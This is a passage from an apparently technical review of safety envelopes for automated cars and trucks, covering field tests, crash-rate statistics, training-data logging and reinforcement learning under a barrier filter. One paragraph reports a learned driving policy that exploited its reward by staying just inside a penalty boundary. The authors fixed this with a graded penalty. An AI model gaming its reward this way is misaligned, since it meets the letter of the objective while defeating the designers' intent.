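After the first test, Gunter and colleagues wrote that the violations without a cut-in were "likely" due to errors and delays in the sensors and actuators, combined with disturbances such as road slope. They did not measure how much each contributed. For the second test, they compared the commanded accelerations with the car's actual accelerations. They hypothesised that modelling errors may have made the car brake less than the formula specified, and that this may have contributed to the violations. The second explanation has more data behind it, but both are still hypotheses.

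The earlier result for an unknown road slope makes the hypothesis plausible. Brakes that are too weak by a fixed amount *e* have the same effect as an unknown downhill push, so the shortfall settles at *T·e*/*k*. For example, the brakes might deliver 1.8 m/s² when told to brake at 2.0. With the Nashville settings, a lasting error of 0.17 m/s² is enough to cause a shortfall of 3.4 metres.

This may also explain why recovery was reliable only for larger violations. If *e* is 0.25 m/s², a shortfall above 5 metres shrinks towards 5 metres, and a smaller one grows towards it. After every serious cut-in, a car with this error would recover only until it was 5 metres short of the safe set. Sensor noise could produce a similar pattern by making slow recoveries hard to detect, so this result alone can't confirm that the brakes were too weak.

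Brakes that deliver only a fixed fraction of the commanded braking would also be consistent with the shortfall. If a lead vehicle brakes from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² for five seconds, and the car starts exactly on the boundary with the same settings, the shortfall reaches 3.3 metres when the car delivers 85 percent of the commanded braking and 4.7 metres when it delivers 80 percent. To reach the 8.7 metres of the first test, the brakes would have to deliver only about 68 percent. Such a large deficit seems less likely than a combination of smaller errors.

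Actuator lag is another possible explanation, since the model with lag in the Link Lab summary fitted the recorded driving better. Under the earlier bound for a time constant of 0.5 seconds, lag alone could explain 3.4 metres after firm braking, but it could explain 8.7 metres only after an emergency stop.

These causes leave different traces in a recording, so an engineer can tell them apart:

- Under lag, the measured braking trails the command while the command is changing, then catches up. Weak brakes stay below the command even during steady braking.
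- A downhill slope can look like weak brakes, but it also affects the car when it is not braking. The engineer needs elevation data to separate the two.
- If the lead speed arrives late, the car may carry out every command exactly and still get too close, because the commands themselves are wrong. To detect this, the engineer has to recalculate them with a more accurate record of the lead vehicle's speed.

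The remedy depends on this diagnosis. A correction table for the control unit can compensate for weak brakes, and the lag-aware limit accounts for lag. If the cause remains unknown, the designer can only add distance.

### Fifteen more metres

The Vanderbilt team used such a distance in its tests with electronic speed limits, described in *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment* (Nice, Gunter and colleagues, 2024). The team kept *T* = 2 s and *k* = 0.1 but set the standstill distance *s0* to 15 metres, which raised the required gap from 60 to 75 metres at 30 m/s and from 20 to 35 metres at 10 m/s. The extra 15 metres is more than enough to absorb errors like those in the first test, since a car that fell 8.7 metres short of the new gap would still be 6.3 metres beyond the old one.

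The extra 15 metres causes the most trouble in slow traffic, where it raises the required time gap from 2 seconds to 3.5 seconds at 10 m/s and to 5 seconds at 5 m/s. Other drivers can easily cut into that space, and every cut-in puts the car outside its enlarged safe set. An evaluation should therefore report violations of the two-second gap and the enlarged gap separately, since entering only the extra 15 metres is much less serious.

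The team ran two equipped RAV4s in the leftmost lane of Interstate 24 during the morning rush hour. Each followed a human-driven car that recorded its own trajectory. The envelope determined the speed for 59.4 percent of the time the system was in control. For the rest, the car followed the posted limit or drove above it to keep up with traffic.

The 59.4 percent of time under intervention reflects how the two programs divided control of the car, not how dangerous the drive was. As in the first test, the nominal controller could not follow another vehicle by itself, so the envelope had to act most of the time in a traffic jam. A nominal controller that already kept a suitable distance would need far fewer interventions on the same road. Nice and colleagues reported this share but not how far the car came inside its required gap, so their test adds little to the evidence on forward invariance.

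Traffic sometimes moved as much as 30 mph faster than the posted limit, so a car that obeyed the sign would have been a slow-moving hazard for the vehicles behind it. An envelope that only caps acceleration cannot make a car go faster, so the team had to address this in the nominal controller. The car used its radar to average the speeds of faster vehicles over the previous five seconds, then drove a set amount below that average whenever the resulting speed was above the posted limit. The drivers mostly set this amount to 2 m/s because 4 m/s felt too slow.

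The car received the posted limits through a mobile phone, which could deliver them late or lose its connection. Neither fault could raise the envelope's cap, because the cap depended only on the radar and the car's own speed. Experimenters can therefore try an unreliable information source in the nominal controller without adding it to the trusted part of the system.

### Trucks on a test track and on Interstate 75

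In *Integrating Safety With Performance in Connected Automated Truck Control*, Alan, He and colleagues (2023) used an envelope to combine safe following with an energy-saving controller. The nominal controller planned a speed profile from the road's elevation, so that the truck could use the descents instead of burning fuel on the climbs. Two safety controllers each calculated an acceleration, one from radar and one from the radio messages of a connected vehicle ahead. The truck followed the lowest of the three commands. An expert driver steered throughout, and the team could switch off the automatic control from a computer to give the driver back the pedals.

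The truck had no ready-made interface for acceleration commands, so the team recorded how it responded to different pedal positions at various speeds and in each gear, then used these measurements to look up the pedal position for a desired acceleration. They corrected for road slope with elevation data collected beforehand. Even so, the truck's speed on the highway differed from its target by up to 0.5 m/s, which the team attributes to air resistance that the low-speed calibration had not captured.

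On a closed track in Indiana, the truck first followed a simulated lead vehicle. The team recorded a real vehicle's position and speed on one run and replayed the recording to the truck on later runs, so that a software fault could not cause a crash and every controller faced the same traffic. In 8 to 10 runs per controller, the combined system used 18 percent less energy on average than the safety controller alone, and the truck's gap to the simulated vehicle never reached zero. The energy-saving controller used 23 percent less when there was no traffic. When the team replaced the recording with a human driver who imitated the same speeds, the results were similar but varied slightly more.

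*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* used the same technique for the hard-braking tests described earlier and evaluated each run by the value of the safety function. With a replayed vehicle, researchers can measure violations that would have been dangerous with a real one, but they can't test the radar because it has nothing to detect.

On the track, Alan and colleagues also tested the override designs compared earlier. One was a simple switch that changed to the safety controller below a fixed time gap and back above it. They ran it three times at each threshold of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, each with an extra 10 metres. The switch typically caused abrupt jumps in the command and uncomfortable driving, especially at the shorter thresholds. Taking the lowest command kept the change at transfer close to zero, because one controller takes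 over from the other when their commands are equal.

On Interstate 75, in ordinary traffic, the truck used 4.3 percent less energy with the energy-saving and safety controllers together than with the safety controllers alone. The energy-saving controller by itself had saved 3.6 percent. Safety controllers that restrict a plan should not improve on it, so differences of this size probably reflect traffic and measurement more than the controllers. The energy-saving controller was active for most of the drive, and the safety controllers took over in three places. In one of those places, an unconnected vehicle was between the truck and the connected vehicle, and only the radar-based controller responded to it.

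When both sensors tracked the same vehicle, the radar gap and the gap calculated from satellite positions differed by up to 3.5 metres. Using the lowest command is the cautious way to handle such disagreements, but an error in either source can then slow the truck unnecessarily, and the satellite positions jumped twice during one run. The 3.5-metre difference is about as large as the biggest shortfall in the 2025 car test, so a violation of a few metres requires a careful reference measurement.

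The truck tests support collision avoidance more than forward invariance. The team replaced the acceleration limit that a barrier function would give with a car-following controller that earlier road experiments had shown to be safe. The barrier proof applies to this combination only if the substitute always satisfies the barrier condition, and Alan and colleagues say only that it might be possible to show this for suitable settings. The truck also had no trailer. *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* gives its mass as 9,000 kilograms and its braking limit as 4 m/s². A loaded truck can weigh about four times as much and would need its own calibration.

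### What three hours of driving can establish

The two Nashville tests add up to 3.07 hours without a collision. By the statistical rule used earlier for the 100-car test, this supports only the conclusion, with 95 percent confidence, that collisions happen less often than about once an hour. A car that crashed once every ten hours on average would be far too dangerous for any road, but it would have had a 74 percent chance of completing both tests without a crash.

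Even this weak bound applies to the car together with its trained driver. If the driver took over in time to prevent a collision, the collision count would still be zero. To judge the envelope alone, the experimenters would have to estimate what would have happened without each takeover, for instance by continuing the episode in a simulation with the measured brake response. Adding the hours together also assumes the risk was the same in both tests, although the roads and traffic differed.

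Claims about recovery can be tested with much less driving than claims about collisions, because cut-ins are frequent. Fifty-five recoveries without a failure support a failure rate below about 5 percent per cut-in. Lowering this bound to 1 percent takes about 300 recoveries in a row, which would take ten hours at the rate of cut-ins in the first test. Showing that collisions happen less than once in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours of driving without a collision.

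However, most cut-ins are mild, and the dangerous ones may be too rare to appear in ten hours. If a vehicle enters 20 metres ahead at a closing speed of 5 m/s, steady braking of only 0.6 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. The earlier eight-metre case, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, requires 6.3 m/s², and the time-gap formula fails in that case even with perfect brakes. Three hundred recoveries from mild cut-ins would therefore provide almost no evidence about dangerous ones.

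Experimenters can sort cut-ins by the braking they require and calculate a separate bound for each group. For example, if only two of the 55 had required more than 3 m/s², the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 78 percent after two successes. The team can produce the missing cases with a replayed vehicle on a closed track instead of waiting for another driver to cause them. They can repeat the eight-metre cut-in thirty times in an afternoon, and can add delays or weaken the brakes. Road tests are then needed only to measure how often each kind of cut-in occurs and how the radar performs in real traffic, which track tests can't show.

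## Fielding a learning controller to gather training data

The envelopes in the Nashville and truck tests supervised hand-written controllers. With a learned controller, each protected drive also produces data for training the next version. These data come from a real road, with real brakes and cut-ins, but they need careful handling because the envelope has changed some commands and kept the car out of many dangerous states.

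### The 100-car test

As of 2023, the CIRCLES test on Interstate 24 was the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole experiment, and Jang and colleagues describe the learned controllers.

In the simulator, the learned car followed speeds recorded on the interstate. The team set the simulated human drivers behind it to amplify changes in speed, as real drivers do in congestion. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps. They used some of the recordings for training and kept others for evaluation.

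The final controller could change only the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control. It received a flag showing whether there was a lead vehicle within about 80 metres, but not the distance to that vehicle. It also received target speeds from a central server, which based them on average speeds over road segments 500 to 800 metres long. These averages were about three minutes old. A car at 30 m/s covers 5.4 kilometres in that time, most of the four-mile test stretch, so the server could warn of slow traffic but not of a vehicle about to brake.

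The controller combined two neural networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for higher speeds. In a simulated bottleneck, the low-speed network raised fuel economy by up to 8.2 percent and the flow of vehicles by more than 14 percent. But on a free-flowing road, it slowed traffic by at least 27 percent. The high-speed network left traffic speed on a free-flowing road almost unchanged, so the team used it there.

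On the road, the factory cruise control provided the protection. In the simulator, the earlier learned controllers, which commanded acceleration directly, had a substitute failsafe that braked at 3 m/s² when the gap became too short. With both vehicles at 30 m/s, it started braking when the gap fell to 30 metres, half the two-second gap.

The team compared its candidate controllers on fuel economy, traffic flow and average speed, and all the percentages above come from simulation. In the cars, the programs exchanged messages through the Robot Operating System, which can store every message with a time stamp and replay it to later software. Such a log shows the settings the policy requested and how the car moved, but not the limit the factory system applied, and the team had only an approximate model of that system. This makes the data harder to reuse than data from an envelope with a known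 formula.

### Learned control of acceleration

*From Sim to Real*, by Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, describes a smaller test from August 2021 in which a learned policy had more control. The policy calculated an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s² from the car's speed, the lead vehicle's speed and the gap between them. Software converted this into a target speed, and FollowerStopper, the hand-written rules for damping traffic waves, was the safety layer.

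This layer was probably far more permissive than the Nashville envelope. With the default settings listed by Jang and colleagues, FollowerStopper leaves the target speed unchanged at any gap above 6 metres, provided the car is not closing in on the vehicle ahead. At 30 m/s, 6 metres is a time gap of 0.2 seconds. Lichtlé and colleagues changed the settings so that the layer would override the policy less often. Fewer overrides make the data easier to use, but such a layer gives little protection if the lead vehicle brakes suddenly. The team told its drivers to switch off the controller whenever they had any doubt about it.

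Four cars with learned controllers drove among human-driven vehicles in a line of eleven and completed three runs safely. Their speeds closely matched those in simulation, and the car whose results the team shows kept a time gap of about three seconds both on the road and in simulation. Traffic was light that day, so the team could not measure a fuel saving on the road and instead estimated one by replaying the recorded drives in the simulator.

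The closest precedent for this method is a test of a reinforcement-learning controller supervised by a control barrier function on a real car, which Gunter and colleagues presented in November 2025. The conference record lists a six-page paper without an abstract, so it shows that the test took place but not how the team trained the policy, how long the car drove or how often the barrier intervened. Figures from the team's 1.9-hour test of a supervised hand-written controller can't be used instead, because a trained policy might drive at the limit far less often.

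### Three uses of a protected car

The simplest use is to run a frozen policy, whose parameters stay fixed during the drive. The 2021 and 2022 tests did this, although CIRCLES changed its software between days.

A team can also train a new policy later on the saved logs. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out an action to see what happens. The team then tests the new policy before letting it drive.

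The third option is to let the algorithm change the policy while the car is driving. By the end of a trip, the policy is no longer the one the team tested, and only the envelope has stayed the same.

A project funded by the US National Science Foundation from February 2025 to January 2028 focuses on offline learning. According to CPS-VO's *Accelerating Societal-Scale Control Design via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers will use data from millions of vehicle miles on I-24 MOTION, an instrumented stretch of interstate near Nashville, and test the resulting controllers in cars on the open road. They also plan a hybrid method in which deployed controllers interact with traffic in real time.

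The project aims to make the design cycle ten times shorter, but nobody has yet demonstrated this. For comparison, the 100-car test came 15 months after the four-car test, and a tenth of that is about six weeks.

A learned car could supply data that recordings of ordinary traffic lack. Human drivers chose almost all of the recorded movements, so there are few examples of a car deliberately opening a three-second gap in a traffic jam. The recordings also cannot show how other drivers would have responded to such a gap. Lichtlé and colleagues left the recorded lead vehicles out of their simulator partly because cut-ins probably depend on the gap that the following car leaves.

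*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* (Udatha, Lyu and Dolan, 2022) has the same problem. It combines barrier functions with learning in two versions, one run in a driving simulator and the other using recorded traffic. Recorded vehicles cannot respond to a merging car, so the second version does not show how real drivers would react, including whether they would make room.

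### A log with the wrong cause

The following log uses the Nashville settings of a two-second gap and *k* = 0.1 per second. The lead vehicle holds 25 m/s, and the policy requests +1.0 m/s² throughout. A real envelope would recalculate its limit twenty times a second, but here it holds each command for one second to keep the numbers simple.

| Time | Gap | Own speed | Nominal command | Executed command | Speed one second later |
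|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 70.0 m | 30.0 m/s | +1.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² | 28.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 66.0 m | 28.0 m/s | +1.0 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² | 27.0 m/s |
| 2 s | 63.5 m | 27.0 m/s | +1.0 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² | 26.5 m/s |

Suppose an engineer stores only the nominal command and fits a model of the car to the log. According to the first row, a request to accelerate at 1 m/s² slows the car by 2 m/s. After three seconds, the gap is 61.8 metres and the car is closing at only 1.5 m/s, so the request appears to be a good choice.

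If the car had accelerated at 1 m/s² for three seconds, it would be travelling at 33 m/s with a gap of 50.5 metres and closing at 8 m/s. A policy trained on the mislabelled rows could therefore accelerate towards slower vehicles. Nobody would notice this while the envelope was on, because the envelope would replace the policy's acceleration requests with braking.

For a model of the car, the remedy is to use the executed command, which agrees with the change in speed in every row. PPO, however, requires storing the nominal command, which the policy itself chose, because it makes that action more or less likely depending on how well it turned out. Using the nominal command is correct if the car and the envelope together count as the system being controlled.

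That approach works only while the envelope stays the same. If the team adds 15 metres of standstill distance, the executed command in the first row changes from −2.0 to −2.75 m/s², and the old log no longer matches the new system. The logged executed commands remain useful because the car responds to them the same way under any envelope.

### Which situations the log leaves out

Deleting every row with an intervention would remove the mislabelled commands, but it would also remove most of the car-following data. In the Vanderbilt test with 15 metres of extra distance, the envelope determined the speed 59.4 percent of the time. Deleting those rows would leave about 24 minutes of each hour, mostly from stretches where no vehicle ahead held the car back.

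A large required gap can also hide how the policy would follow another vehicle. With the extra 15 metres, a policy that aims for a three-second gap, as the 2021 cars did, could keep it only above 15 m/s (34 mph). The log would then contain almost no data on how the policy itself behaves in stop-and-go traffic, which these controllers are meant to improve.

States near danger are rare in the log because the envelope prevents many of them. A policy can behave badly in states it seldom meets, as the 2021 test showed with very large gaps rather than dangerously small ones. Lichtlé and colleagues penalised gaps above 120 metres, so the simulated car soon stopped opening them and the policy gradually lost any sensible response to them. At high speed with a gap above 150 metres, it slowed down when it should have caught up.

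Such gaps still appeared on the road when lead vehicles changed lanes, and the radar reported 250 metres whenever it lost the vehicle ahead in a curve. The team had to add a rule that gradually replaced the policy's command with an acceleration of 0.75 m/s² at large gaps. Short gaps can cause the same problem, because an envelope may keep the car from creating them during training, but a cut-in can still create one later.

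Replaying logs in a simulator can make these cases even rarer. When a simulated car follows more closely than the real one did, a recorded cut-in may leave it with an impossibly short gap. Lichtlé and colleagues corrected for this by giving the simulated car the real car's gap after the cut-in, unless its own gap had already been shorter. If a cut-in would leave 12 metres in the simulation but left 27 on the road, the simulated car gets 27. This is reasonable for estimating fuel use, but it removes the hardest cut-ins from a safety test.

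A policy can also come to depend on the limits around it. In the third version of the CIRCLES controller, a rule forced the simulated car to accelerate when it fell too far behind. Jang and colleagues report that the policy kept the maximum distance this rule allowed, even though its reward already included a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The penalty applied only once the car crossed the boundary, so driving just inside it gave the highest reward. The fourth version added a small penalty that grew with the gap, and the simulated car then kept reasonable distances.

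### How well the remedies work

Four studies tested learning under some kind of envelope. Three used only simulation: *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021), *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025), and *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026). The fourth, *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022), also trained a physical one-tenth-scale car.

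| Study | Setting | Response to an unsafe command | Safety during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuutti and colleagues | Simulated car following | Harder braking, reward reduced by 0.1 | No collisions, compared with 30 without the envelope |
| Evans and colleagues | Real small-scale car on a track | Steering towards the centre line, reward of −1, end of episode | No crashes |
| Squires and colleagues | Simulated aircraft and merging cars | Barrier override | No safety violations |
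| Xu and colleagues | Simulated roundabout and intersection | Small correction where possible, penalty proportional to the change | No collisions during fine-tuning |

A useful log contains the nominal command, the executed command, the envelope's current limit, and separate flags for envelope interventions and driver takeovers. It also includes the measured acceleration, because real brakes may not deliver the commanded deceleration. Ten values stored twenty times a second take less than 3 megabytes an hour. The team should also save the envelope's settings with every drive.

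None of the four studies isolates the effect of keeping these records, but two show how they can be used. In earlier work, Kuutti and colleagues retrained a network to copy the commands from interventions. Xu and colleagues let the simulator execute the filtered command but stored the action the policy had chosen, as PPO-type algorithms require.

Evans and colleagues instead avoided the mislabelling by ending the training episode at each intervention, so the algorithm never attributed the supervisor's movement to the policy's steering angle. In the log above, the first row would become a request for +1.0 m/s² with a reward of −1, and the episode would end there. This method is simple and correct, but it discards everything that happens after the intervention. On a freeway, the policy would learn little about recovering from a cut-in, since the envelope often intervenes as soon as the other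 vehicle arrives.

**Penalising interventions.** In the first row, every request above −2.0 m/s² has the same result under the envelope, so the results give the algorithm no basis for preferring a request for zero acceleration to one for +1.0 m/s². A fixed penalty discourages both equally. Xu and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so that it indicates which way to adjust the policy. The envelope changes a request for +1.0 by 3 m/s² and a request for zero by 2 m/s², so the penalty for the first is 1.5 times as large.

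Kuutti and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty, which reached the same level of reward but took longer. The effect of the penalty may have been small because their reward was highest at a two-second gap, while the envelope began to brake only when the gap fell to 1.6 seconds or a collision was 2.5 seconds away. A controller that drove well in that simulation seldom triggered the envelope. The penalty would matter much more if the reward favoured driving right at the limit.

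A penalty for interventions cannot be the only reward on a freeway, because a car that controls its own speed could avoid every intervention by falling far behind or stopping. The CIRCLES reward therefore also needed terms for large gaps and for departing from the target speed. The penalty alone was enough for the small-scale car, which had to steer round a track at a constant 2 m/s.

The clearest test of what a policy has learned is to run it without the envelope after training, in simulation or on a closed track. Kuutti and colleagues did this in 120 simulated drives totalling up to ten hours. A deliberately small network trained without the envelope crashed in all 120, while the same network trained with it never crashed. Training with the envelope helped a larger, well-tuned network less. Neither version crashed, and the smallest time gap rose only from 1.53 to 1.69 seconds.

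Xu and colleagues started with policies that collided often and trained them further with the filter on. When they then switched the filter off, collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. Further training without a filter, using a more conventional reward, reduced collisions only to 0.59 per kilometre. After training with the filter, more vehicles per second reached their destinations than before, so the policies were not avoiding collisions by stopping. The filter, when on, changed 6.1 percent of their actions, down from 13.7 percent.

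The runs with a filter also had the proportional penalty, so the study does not separate the two effects. Another run used no filter but penalised each action that would have violated the safety condition. It produced policies about as safe as the filtered ones, but the simulated vehicles collided 0.96 times per kilometre during training. The filter's main advantage is therefore that vehicles do not crash while they learn, which matters far more on a road than in a simulator.

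Policies trained on one road layout were also less safe on another. The safest policies that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the layout used in training and 0.59 times per kilometre on the other. The envelope should therefore stay on when a policy moves to a new freeway, even if it rarely intervened on the old one.

Squires and colleagues found that learning worked even with an override that was not designed to stay close to the nominal command, and that performance was still competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that the form of the override matters less for learning than one might expect, at least in their two simulated tasks. It still matters on a road, where too strong a correction causes unnecessary braking.

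Learning under an envelope can also be fast. Cheng et al. found in simulation that a barrier function shortens training by ruling out unsafe trials. The small-scale car learned to drive from a random starting policy in about 800 steps, or 80 seconds of driving, although the whole process took ten minutes because the car stopped every 20 steps to train. The car encountered only fixed walls, and its supervisor looked up safe states in a table calculated for that track. In Xu and colleagues' study, all vehicles cooperated and shared their positions and routes by radio. None of these experiments included a human driver cutting in.

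### Widening the permitted region in stages

A team that wants data from more difficult states can start with a wide margin and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Lichtlé and colleagues took a similarly gradual approach, testing their policy in a second simulator and then on a real car following a simulated vehicle. Next, a passenger read the policy's target speeds aloud to a driver, who followed them unless they seemed unsafe. The policy then controlled the car in light traffic and finally in heavy traffic.

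The following plan adds an envelope to that sequence. The numbers are examples based on the Nashville tests.

| Stage | What the policy may do | Evidence needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent running | Calculate commands while a person drives | Commands arrive on time, and the logged limits match a separate calculation |
| 2. Closed track | Control the car behind a replayed vehicle | No collision in 30 repeats of each hard case, including weak brakes and an eight-metre cut-in |
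| 3. Light traffic | Drive with a required gap of two seconds plus 15 metres | No unexplained takeover, and shortfalls no larger than on the track |
| 4. Heavy traffic | Drive with the same gap | 300 following episodes without a shortfall above 5 metres, apart from those caused by cut-ins |
| 5. Smaller margin | Drive with two seconds plus 10 metres, then plus 5 metres | The stage 4 test again after each reduction |
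| 6. New policy | Drive after offline training on the logs | Stages 1 to 3 again, then stage 4 at the current margin |

The first stage can reveal software faults and give a first estimate of how often the envelope would intervene. It cannot show how the policy would drive, because the human driver decides which states the car reaches. The second stage needs an envelope with a minimum-braking rule, because the plain time-gap formula fails in the eight-metre cut-in. Thirty successes in a row support a failure rate below about 10 percent for that case. That many trials are enough to find serious faults but far from enough to prove safety.

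By the same statistical rule, 300 episodes without a large shortfall are evidence that large shortfalls occur in fewer than about 1 percent of episodes. Collecting that many episodes would take about five and a half hours at the pace of the first Nashville test. Episodes from the same morning resemble each other, so the team should spread them over several days and drivers.

The margin should always exceed the largest shortfall measured so far. The largest shortfall in the first Nashville test was 8.7 metres, which would allow a reduction from 15 to 10 metres but not to 5. The largest in the second test was 3.4 metres, which would allow a margin of 5 metres, but only in similar congestion. Each reduction also benefits the data. With a 5-metre margin, a policy that prefers a three-second gap can maintain it at speeds as low as 5 m/s, compared with 15 m/s under the initial 15-metre margin.

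The team should not reduce the margin and change the policy at the same time, because it could not tell which change had caused a new problem. If a shortfall exceeds the threshold, the team restores the previous margin until it has found the cause. A low intervention rate alone does not justify reducing the margin, since the policy may have encountered little traffic.

Some evidence carries over to a new policy. The check of the envelope's code remains valid. Road results from a crude controller that always pushes against the limit also carry over, because they are close to a worst case for the gap. Results from a cautious policy carry over less well, because the next policy may drive at the limit far more often.

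Learning while driving would be the last step. A learning algorithm randomly varies its commands, including braking, which the Nashville envelope does not limit. A random command of −3 m/s² lasting one second would slow the car by 7 mph on an open road, with no warning to the driver behind. The team would also have to limit braking whenever the envelope does not require the car to brake.

The team would also have to decide where the training takes place. A car on a freeway cannot stop every two seconds of driving to update its policy, as the small-scale car could. A separate computer could update the policy during the drive, but the new policy would then take control without being tested. Training overnight gives the team time to test each new policy in the simulator and the first stages of the plan, so updating during the drive is worth considering only if a day's delay slows the learning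 substantially.
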